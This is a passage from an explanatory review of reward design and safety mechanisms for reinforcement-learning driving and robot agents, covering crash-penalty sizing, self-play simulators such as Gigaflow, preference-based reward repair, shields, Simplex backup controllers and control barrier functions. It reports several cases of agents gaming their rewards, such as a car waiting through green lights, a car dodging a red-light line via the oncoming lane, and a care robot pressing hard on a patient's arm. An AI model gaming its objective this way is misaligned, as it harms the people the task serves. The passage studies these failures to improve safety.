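Suppose a car earns 10 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing halfway. Driving and parking are worth the same at 10 / 10 = 1 successful trip per crash, or 1.5 × 10 = 15 km between crashes. This reward therefore favors driving for any car that goes more than 15 km between crashes. If the public wants at least 800,000 km (about 500,000 miles) between crashes, the break-even point must rise to 79,999.5 successful trips per crash. A crash must then be worth −799,995, or roughly −800,000, so the original penalty was too small by a factor of about 80,000.

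The results for the two rewards that had passed the second check were 0.11 km and 1.02 km per crash. The stricter one subtracted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a crash at v metres per second, but the car's usual speed was so low that it lost only about 2,300 points in a crash. The reward also subtracted 0.1 points for every tenth of a second, so even a car that stayed parked until the two-minute limit lost 120 points.

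For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the normal rate for that age by 37. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would still score higher by driving than by parking. The estimates depend on guesses about route lengths and speeds, but better guesses are unlikely to close a gap that large.

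A trained car may crash much less often than the indifference point of its reward allows. If the car can avoid a crash without giving up other reward, even a small penalty is enough to make avoiding it worthwhile. The size of the penalty matters when driving safely means giving up other reward, for example when the car has to slow down at every blind corner in case a child is there.

### Why the penalties stay small

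Designers have a practical reason to keep penalties small. Partway through training, an agent might arrive on nine trips out of ten and crash on the other. If a crash scores −10, the agent earns an average of 8 points per trip and keeps practising. If a crash scores −800,000, it loses an average of 79,991 points per trip, so its best option is to stay parked, where it learns nothing about driving.

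*DriveMind* (2025) describes agents that barely moved after being trained on a reward of −1 for a collision and nothing else. A richer reward with a heavy collision penalty produced comfortable but often overcautious driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) keeps the penalty small so that, early in training, the agent doesn't lose points for starting to drive.

Knox and colleagues answer that an agent which refuses to drive under a realistic penalty has correctly learned that it isn't safe enough yet. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. They argue that the best penalty for training depends on the agent's current skill, but the harm done by a crash doesn't. This seems right in principle, but in 2021 they still left it to future research to demonstrate that the approach works.

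Designers who start with a good policy don't necessarily raise the collision penalty. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve a planner beyond what it learned from expert demonstrations, but still scores a collision at −1 and progress at up to 1. It includes both terms partly because a planner might otherwise crawl along to avoid collisions.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

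The weights in these rewards seldom come from an estimate of harm. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

Designers catch blatant loopholes by adjusting the reward after watching trained agents, which may be why the 19 papers contained no catastrophic ones. But this fits the reward to one algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the ones they watched, which is when a hidden error is most likely to appear. They do not object to tuning a separate shaping reward, or to changing the true reward because a designer has learned something about what people want.

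Language models can now do the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward as computer code, trains a robot on it in simulation, and revises the code based on the results. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained robots. In one task, a robot that had to scratch a simulated patient's itch earned at least 75 percent of the benchmark's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

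The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task agreed well with the benchmark score for simple handling tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for care tasks (0.36). One likely reason is that video doesn't show force. There were only two raters, so the correlations could change with more, but the force on the arm was measured and doesn't depend on the raters' judgements. Automating the search for a reward makes it faster to find one that scores well, but doesn't establish whether the score measures good care.

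### Driving rewards since 2021

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found many of the same faults three years later. The simplest safety term was still a fixed penalty for any collision, the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Most of the papers it reviewed added their reward terms together, and none adjusted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather. The only method it found for validating a reward was the eight checks, which it considered impractical to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving.

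Hints about how to drive also remain common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that used CARLA and found distance from the lane centre among the most frequent reward terms. The survey includes older work, some of which Knox and colleagues had already criticised, so it can't show whether these hints are becoming less common.

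Some reward designs are clearly better than others. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to others, and made the penalty for a crash rise with speed. They also stopped penalising a car for running out of time, because a driver sometimes has to wait and the penalty gave the car a reason to hit an obstacle instead of waiting behind it. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, their reward led to 21 percent fewer collisions on average than the rewards they compared it with.

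Jaeger and colleagues removed the hints. Under a popular older reward, their agent sometimes learned to wait at green lights. It earned points for having the correct speed at a red light, which is zero, so it let the short green phase pass and collected more points at the next red. The team replaced that reward with the percentage of the route completed, reduced for lesser violations such as speeding, and ended the trip at any collision. When they quadrupled the experience used in each round of training, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 with the older reward and rose from 21 to 38 with the simple one. This supports the case against hints, though the agent with the older reward failed mostly because it got stuck not driving, not because it found a cleverer loophole.

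Even so, the simple reward fails the crash check. Completing the route earns 100 points and a collision subtracts 1, so a car that crashes halfway earns about 49, while a parked car earns 0. A trip without a crash still scores highest, but a car that can't avoid every crash scores better by driving than by staying parked, provided it gets past the first 1 percent of the route.

Other recent penalties are also small. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and takes away 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and takes away a random amount between 0 and 3 for a collision, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. The table applies the indifference formula to these rewards. It counts only arrival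 and collision, and scores a parked car as zero. For Jaeger and colleagues, it also counts progress, because progress is their main reward.

| Reward | Arrival | Crash | Trip lengths per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CorrectionPlanner* | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | −0.5 to −1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0.9 |
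| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 1.1 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, largest penalty at 10 m/s | 1 | −4 | 4.5 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 100 | 49 | None, since a crash halfway beats parking |
| Worked example at 800,000 km per crash | 10 | −799,995 | 80,000 |

The other terms in these rewards would change the figures, and a separate limit on risk could rule out driving that the reward alone allows. But comfort or lane-keeping terms seem unlikely to make up for a factor of tens of thousands. Designers have improved the form of their rewards much more than the size of the crash penalty.

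A newer form of reward partly avoids the trade-off. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), the reward is mainly progress multiplied by factors for things like speed and comfort, but a collision replaces everything the car would have earned over a 3.2-second stretch with −5. The car therefore can't make up for a collision by driving fast in those seconds, though it can still keep what it earned before them.

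### Learning the reward from people

If designers are bad at choosing weights, they could learn the reward from other people instead. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from recordings of good drivers. In *preference learning*, people compare two trips and say which is better. The method usually assumes that a person prefers trip A to trip B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B))), where G is a trip's total reward. If the totals are equal, each trip has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a trip that is 2 points better has an 88 percent chance. The computer adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the answers.

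Traditionally, both methods learn only the weights of the reward's terms, and a designer still has to list the terms. A neural network can learn the terms as well, but Knox and colleagues see no way to verify a learned reward without already knowing the right one. They consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly in cars, and suggest applying their checks to learned rewards too.

Learning a reward from nothing also takes many comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore keep the designer's reward and learn a correction, so that the new reward is the old one plus g(s, a, s′), where s′ is the state that follows the action. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

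1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Pair its trips with trips by a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask which trip in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

The fitting step discourages changes where the original reward already ranked a pair of trips correctly. Where the reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the worse trip's score over raising the better one's, on the reasoning that most reward hacking comes from giving too much credit to something bad.

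They tested the method on the merging, pandemic and insulin tasks, and on a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. In all four, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference policy, and the method matched or beat every alternative given the same number of comparisons. After two rounds, it did much better than learning a reward from scratch in every task except merging, where the two performed equally well. It also worked well when the reference policy was random, which matters because a developer with a flawed reward may not have a good policy to compare against.

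However, a computer generated the answers from the true reward, with some randomness, because asking enough experts would have cost too much. A real expert would have had to compare whole episodes, and an insulin episode contains 5,760 dosing decisions. People may also make consistent errors, which random noise doesn't reproduce. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the measure can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

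Longer training on the repaired merging and pandemic rewards did no harm, but on the repaired insulin reward it eventually made the patient's results worse. The repair had evidently left an error that appeared only with longer training, which is the danger Knox and colleagues describe.

### Whether a list of terms can describe good driving or good care

The main objection to correcting the objective first is that no one can write a fully correct one. Good driving and good medical care involve more than any finite list of reward terms can capture, so a developer who waits for a correct reward will never release a system.

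Knox and colleagues themselves give some of the best evidence that a correct objective is hard to define. When they tried to define progress as the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway scored the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though they would much rather use the second service. Obeying the law was even harder to measure, because fines, hours in court and time in prison have no common unit. Late braking can also frighten a passenger even when it is perfectly safe. They don't claim to have solved the problem. The care robot that scratched the patient's arm had a similar gap in its instructions, because people describing a task usually say what to achieve and leave out most of how to do it.

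Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which makes the terms comparable. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. At a dollar a point, the 800,000-point penalty in the worked example is about 7 percent of that value, which isn't excessive for a crash that could kill someone. A common unit helps the designer weight the outcomes in the objective, but it doesn't help with any the designer forgot.

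Another answer is to rank the terms instead of weighting them. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues recommends a *rulebook*, in which more important rules take priority over less important ones. But every car that moves takes some risk, so a strict ranking that puts progress last favours a car that never moves. For this reason, Abouelazm and colleagues gave progress the same rank as risk when they built their own ranked reward a year later. They also turned the ranking back into a weighted sum.

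In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) accept that the list will be incomplete. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. A reward written for dry roads, for example, is weak evidence of what the designer would want on a flooded one. In a new situation, their agent considers several objectives that fit the evidence and plans cautiously, which reduced harmful side effects in their tests. This approach is probably the best answer to the objection because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the flood, but a taxi that is cautious about everything unfamiliar may not be very useful.

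A designer can also search for the missing terms. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes test roads likely to expose a flawed reward. The useful roads did not always look difficult. The flawed reward led the car to crash on one nearly empty road with only two other vehicles. The researchers used a simulated designer who always knew what good driving was. A real designer has to recognise bad behaviour, and someone who watched only the video of the scratching robot could easily have missed the force on the patient's arm.

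## The view that training at scale in simulation produces safe drivers

Other researchers argue that an agent with a fairly crude reward can become a safe driver if it practises enough, and that only a simulator can give it enough dangerous situations to practise on. Near-crashes are rare in road tests and recordings, but a simulator can produce millions of them without hurting anybody.

The method is self-play, as in KataGo's training. The other players, which in driving are the other cars, improve along with the agent, so training keeps getting harder without anyone designing the scenarios. *TerraZero* (2026) credits this effect for breakthroughs in Go and expects it to produce them in driving too.

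### How Gigaflow trains a driver

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple and described by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Training works as follows:

1. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users at random places on an artificial town map.
2. Every road user gets a destination, a body size and its own reward weights.
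3. One neural network drives all of them. Every 0.3 simulated seconds, it receives the positions and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users, the road layout and the traffic lights, and picks one of 12 changes to the vehicle's acceleration and turning.
4. The learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it turned out better than a second network had predicted. About 80 percent of steps go almost exactly as predicted, so the algorithm discards them and learns from the rest.

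In a full run, the simulated road users drove 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The run cost less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total.

The reward has nine terms, and the simulator draws most of their weights at random for each road user. Passing a waypoint always earns 1 point. A collision subtracts between 0 and 3 points, plus another 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, and crossing a stop line at a red light subtracts between 0 and 1. A road user with a low collision weight drives aggressively, one with a low red-light weight tends to run lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. The network receives only the weights of the road user it is driving, so it has to cope with others whose intentions it can't observe. In the simulator, up to 5 percent of road users are also occasionally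 blind to other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake hard for no reason. After training, developers can get a cautious driver by choosing cautious weights.

The researchers had to work around one weakness in this reward. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.999 for every 0.3 seconds of delay, so waiting reduces the value of the points a car expects to earn. If a car expects 4 more points, a 10-second wait reduces their value by about 0.13 points and a 60-second wait by about 0.72. At a 60-second light, a car with a red-light penalty of 0.5 would therefore do better to drive through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, and found that the trained cars also waited at much longer ones in later tests. The cars waited because they had never trained at lights long enough to make driving through worthwhile, even though the reward would not have deterred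 them from running the longer ones.

Practice on this scale produced skills that shorter training did not. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion steps, those in the farthest lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion all of them did so reliably. In a second test, where three streams of traffic had to merge without lights, the cars needed a trillion steps to master left turns across traffic and U-turns.

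### Three million kilometres between incidents

The same policy then beat the best earlier systems on three public benchmarks, even though most of those systems had been designed or trained for the benchmark they were tested on. It averaged 94.7 points out of 100 on CARLA, where the best earlier system averaged 88.3, and scored 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan and 99.2 against 94.3 on Waymax. The policy had already trained on altered copies of the CARLA maps in Gigaflow. But nuPlan and Waymax use scenes from real traffic, and the policy had never trained on human driving.

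The best-known result comes from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, whose trained policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. They counted any collision or departure from the road as an incident. American drivers average about 800,000 km per police-reported crash.

This result partly answers the objection from Knox and colleagues about small penalties. In the long test, the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second was only 4 points, equal to the reward for reaching four waypoints. By the indifference formula, an agent maximising this reward would accept a crash every few trips. Yet the cars almost never crashed, probably because they seldom had to give up other reward to avoid a crash.

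However, the test conditions were favourable. Each car shared the road with 49 copies of itself, all with weights for safe driving. The researchers had removed the random errors in steering and acceleration, used ordinary traffic-light timings, and let the cars make decisions 15 times a second. They also made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side so the cars kept more distance.

The policy's record on Waymax suggests how much this mattered. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes of eight seconds each. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that five were avoidable and their policy's fault. In most of the others, one of the benchmark's simple rule-following cars swerved into the policy's car, or the scene began with two road users already overlapping. Five collisions in 98 hours of driving is about one every 20 hours, while 17.5 years is about 153,000 hours. These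 figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Waymax scenes are short, contain sensor errors and include many difficult interactions. But with a gap this large, the 3 million km must have depended heavily on who else was on the road. KataGo's blind spot also stayed hidden as long as KataGo played against copies of itself.

### A drone that learned to race in simulation

Policies trained in simulation can control physical machines. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a drone called Swift in a simulator, then raced it against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest race time. The team had first measured how the real drone's perception and movement differed from those in the simulator, and corrected the simulator to match.

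Drone racing is still much closer to a game than driving is. The track is known in advance, the gates don't move, and there is only one opponent. Most of Swift's ten losses involved a crash, but a crash in a race means losing only a drone and a point.

### Tartu's attempt to build a driver for a real city

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to run a self-play policy on a real car in their city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes how they trained the policy on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They followed Gigaflow's approach with a different simulator and a similar reward.

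| Event | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +1 | +0.25 |
| Collision at v metres per second | −(0 to 3) − 0.1v | −(0 to 1) × (1 + 0.1v) |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) | −(0 to 1) × (1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing a red stop line | −(0 to 1) | −(0 to 1) |
| Harsh acceleration, per step | Small penalty | Small penalty |
| Lane position, direction and forward movement | Small rewards and penalties | Small rewards and penalties |

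The last row consists of the kind of hints that Knox and colleagues advise against. Neither column includes anything about giving way to pedestrians.

The Tartu policies, which used two different networks, averaged 25 and 23 points on CARLA, much lower than Gigaflow. The second network, a transformer, came closer to Gigaflow on Waymax, with 96.4 points, but collided in 2.2 percent of scenes, five times as often. On CARLA, it hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, and lost points mainly by taking wrong turns, getting stuck, leaving the road and breaking traffic rules. Part of the gap may be due to scale, since the network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and was trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. Its training also didn't include CARLA's maps.

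Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. In about 84 percent, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red, and CARLA counted a violation because the car had not yet fully entered the intersection. The other 16 percent were cases of reward hacking. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection, and the car avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the end of the line and enter on red. On a real street, this manoeuvre would put the car in the path of oncoming traffic. Gigaflow ran very few red lights with what seems to be almost the same penalty, and the Tartu team could not explain why.

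The policy also had no reward for obeying stop signs, and it ignored many of them. The map didn't distinguish them from the far more common give-way signs, so the team did not want the car to stop unless another vehicle was coming. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 percent happened when the car had nobody to give way to, and in 24 percent it gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14 percent, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

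The policy had learned to avoid collisions but not which car had priority. The team tested this in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of cases, and hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter.

The results with pedestrians were similar. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39 percent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 percent, drove past behind them in 71 percent, and drove past in front of them in 15 percent. None of this violates the reward as written, because nobody was hit. A real pedestrian would probably find this driving unacceptable and might stop or step back in alarm, which the simulated pedestrians never do because they follow fixed paths.

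### Adding a small amount of human driving

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that self-play has mostly succeeded in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Driving, however, depends on shared conventions. Several rules for who goes first at a junction would work, as long as both drivers follow the same one. In self-play, copies of one policy learn by driving with each other, so they can settle on a convention that no human follows.

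Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to fix this without adding reward terms. They object that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned terms, although its developers call the reward minimalistic. Their own reward gives 1 point for reaching the destination and takes away 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They first trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then trained a second policy by self-play and penalised it for straying from the first. The penalty is proportional to

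D = Σ τ(a) × ln(τ(a) / π(a)),

where τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model takes action a in a given situation, π(a) is the probability that the self-play policy does, and the sum covers all actions. Suppose the imitation model would brake with a probability of 90 percent. If the self-play policy would also brake 90 percent of the time, D is 0. At 50 percent, D is about 0.37, and at 10 percent it is about 1.76. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where the reward makes it worthwhile.

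Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in traffic replayed from recordings of human drivers. Without human data, the policy caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenes. This fell to 0.7 percent with 30 minutes of data and 0.6 percent with three hours. The share of collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent. The policy also kept more distance and drove more slowly, taking an average of 64 steps per trip instead of 38. However, with 30 minutes of data it left the road more often, in 1.4 percent of scenes instead of 0.6 percent.

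These are large improvements on a poor starting point. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so 0.7 percent means about one at-fault collision every 21 minutes of driving. Some of those collisions were hard to avoid, because replayed cars follow their recorded paths and can't react to the policy's car. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the rate was between 2.1 and 2.8 percent.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, in which a large model of human driving scored every action during self-play. This raised a standard measure of realism from 0.710 to 0.741. More realistic driving isn't necessarily safer, though. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, a pure imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings was the most realistic but caused more than twice as many collisions as a model trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human data.

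### Training from what a camera can see

Most self-play policies receive a list of nearby road users from the simulator, including any behind a building, but a real car has no such list. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that draws what four cameras on each car would see, using simple coloured shapes, and trained a policy on these images by self-play.

They then tested the camera policy at blind corners hiding an oncoming car. It approached more slowly than a policy with the full list, so it was farther from the hidden car when that car came into view. At similar corners with nothing behind them, it approached just as slowly, while the other policy sped up because its list showed an empty road. Some of the apparent skill of a policy with the full list evidently comes from information that no real car would have.

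However, the camera policy made other errors more often. In ordinary simulated traffic, its at-fault collision rate was 0.060, compared with 0.037 for a similar policy that used the simulator's list of measurements, and its rate of red-light violations was 0.058, compared with 0.009. Yin and colleagues suggest that it missed traffic lights because they cover only a few pixels in its small images. On road layouts from Waymo's recordings, the camera policy had the lower collision rate, 0.006 compared with 0.029, probably because the drawn images change less from one map to another than the lists of measurements do.

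### Adding rewards for traffic rules

Sisask and colleagues propose closing the red-light loophole with an extra penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red. They also propose penalising cars for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. They have not tested either change. Gigaflow offers indirect evidence that such penalties work, since lowering the red-light weight made its cars more likely to run red lights. But this doesn't show that the penalty covers everything the rule is meant to prevent, only that changing it affects how the cars drive.

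Giving way is harder to reward, because the Tartu team has not found a general way to compute whether a car has given way. Training at greater scale doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to define the rule or supply examples of people following it.

### What the simulator leaves out

More simulated driving helps with situations that a simulator rarely produces, but not with those it can't produce. Gigaflow adds random noise to what its cars observe, but doesn't explicitly model objects that block the view. It also moves every road user with the same equations, so its pedestrians are in effect very small vehicles that have to steer. The Tartu simulator assumes perfect perception, which Sisask and colleagues consider unrealistic for a real car.

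People who don't cooperate are a partial exception, because a simulator can include reckless drivers. In the Tartu team's simulation, reckless road users, those with a collision weight below 0.1, made up about a tenth of the total, so roughly 19 percent of random pairs would include one. They were involved in 49 percent of collisions, and it made little difference how careful the other driver was. Practice with reckless drivers had not taught the careful ones to avoid them, at least at this scale.

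More practice has diminishing returns, even in situations that the simulator contains. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that a policy learns common situations early and then keeps repeating the same failures. Their method returns to a moment before a failure, retries with a more cautious or more aggressive driving style, and trains the policy on the attempts that succeed without causing trouble for others. Using 1 percent as much simulated driving as the original training, this method balanced safety and finishing the trip better than more self-play did.

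Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a policy on simple drawings and then adapted its perception to real camera images, leaving the planning part unchanged. In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings, the policy scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained to imitate people. Its average speed in collisions was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitating network. In the scenes with the most hostile traffic, though, it scored 21.6 to the imitating network's 32.5, often because it gave way until it got stuck. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their training simulator can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting.

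None of these experiments put a self-play policy in a car on a public road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that their work took place entirely in simulation and that claims about the physical world would need further techniques. Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for real use, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to real roads.

Companies have gone further, but their products don't rely on self-play alone. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, reports that it trains its SuperDrive system with self-play "anchored in real miles". A separate safety layer checks the planned paths for collisions before the truck follows one. Waymo also trains its Driver in simulation and combines this with real driving data and other checks. A good safety record for either company would be evidence that the combination is safe, but it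 wouldn't show how safely the learned policy would drive on its own.

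## The view that fixed limits should surround the learned part

The safety layer on PlusAI's trucks is a *runtime limit*, a separate mechanism that overrides a learned policy when the policy's action would break a stated safety condition. Control engineers and researchers in formal methods, the mathematical checking of computer systems, want developers to rely much more on such mechanisms. They argue that nobody has to trust a learned policy if something simpler can overrule it. Proving anything about a large neural network is very hard, but a rule for when to brake can be short enough for a person or a theorem-proving program to check.

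Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that checking the limit gets no harder as the learned policy grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check when they change the policy. A limit that prevents crashes could also let a designer keep the small crash penalties that help an agent learn, because the reward would no longer have to prevent crashes by itself. But Hobbs and colleagues want a limit to add to engineers' confidence in a policy, not replace it.

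### Training under a constraint

The mildest mechanism works only during training. The designer defines a cost separately from the reward, for example 1 point per collision, and chooses a threshold d. Training then looks for the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward and J_c the expected total cost. A common method trains the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises λ while the cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer therefore chooses how much harm to tolerate instead of guessing a penalty. Someone who wants 800,000 km between crashes can, in principle, write that figure into the threshold.

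Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the threshold applies to an average. A limit of 1 cost point per trip allows 99 trips with 0 points and one with 100. They propose a method and prove that, in problems with a finite number of states, it keeps the agent safe at all times once training has converged. When they used neural networks on continuous tasks, which the proof doesn't cover, violations fell to nearly zero.

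Many algorithms of this kind may also break the constraint while the agent is learning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by generating many plausible models of the world and requiring the policy to respect the threshold in all of them. With high probability, the policy then respects it in the real world too. The proof requires a starting model whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Vignola and colleagues consider some prior knowledge of this kind unavoidable, because without it nobody can certify any policy as safe. Their guarantee covers the expected cost, so a single trip can still exceed the threshold.

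### Shields that remove unsafe actions

A *shield* either gives an agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, and it stays in place after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in advance from safety rules written in a formal language and a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond. They treat the problem as a game in which the surroundings may make any move the model allows. An action counts as safe only if the agent can go on obeying the rules afterwards, whichever of these moves the surroundings make.

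In one worked example, an agent opens and closes the valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear. If the agent opened the valve at 95 litres, up to 6 more litres could flow in before the valve could close, and the tank could overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres.

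Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a simulated car that had to circle a block without hitting the walls. The car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent performed as well as it had without the shield.

The shield has to stay on because the agent may never learn to act safely without it. If the agent receives the normal reward after the shield corrects an unsafe action, it has no reason to stop choosing such actions. Penalising those choices helps, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them.

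The proof holds only if the surroundings behave as the model allows. If a faulty supply delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve when the tank held 93 litres could let in 9 more and flood it, even if the shield worked as designed.

### Backup controllers that take over

A *backup controller* takes over the whole system when the main controller is no longer operating safely. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

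The main controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun installing the system less than two years earlier.

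A monitor must act before a crash becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still obeys the rule against hitting walls, but it would need about 125 metres to stop if it braked at 8 m/s². The monitor therefore has to keep the car in the smaller set of states from which the backup can still prevent a crash. It can do this by repeatedly simulating the backup manoeuvre as the car drives. As long as the simulated car stops before the wall, the main controller keeps control.

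In the traditional design, the backup controller kept control permanently once it had taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the neural network when it is safe to do so and retrains the network while the system runs. One of its case studies is an artificial pancreas. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design in which the backup controller doesn't need to be verified in advance, because the monitor does its checks while the system is running. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding despite sometimes giving unsafe commands.

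*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that keeps learning while it walks through real forests. A backup controller takes over when the robot's state leaves a set that the designers have defined as safe, and the robot also learns from the backup's actions. The reasoning of Hobbs and colleagues implies that this set needs to stop short of the true limits, because a backup that takes over at the limit may act too late.

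### Control barrier functions

Switching controllers can be abrupt, and a *control barrier function* allows smaller corrections. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain, the engineer chooses a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x. It is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The system may take an action u only if

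ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as less of it remains, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the policy's action satisfies the inequality, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, a filter substitutes the closest action that does.

For cruise control, Ames and colleagues use the margin h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the following car's speed and τ is a minimum time gap. Suppose τ is 2 seconds, α(h) is 0.5h, and a car at 20 m/s follows one at a steady 18 m/s. If the following car accelerates at a, h changes at −2 − 2a m/s.

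| Distance to the car ahead | Margin h | Fastest the margin may shrink | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² |
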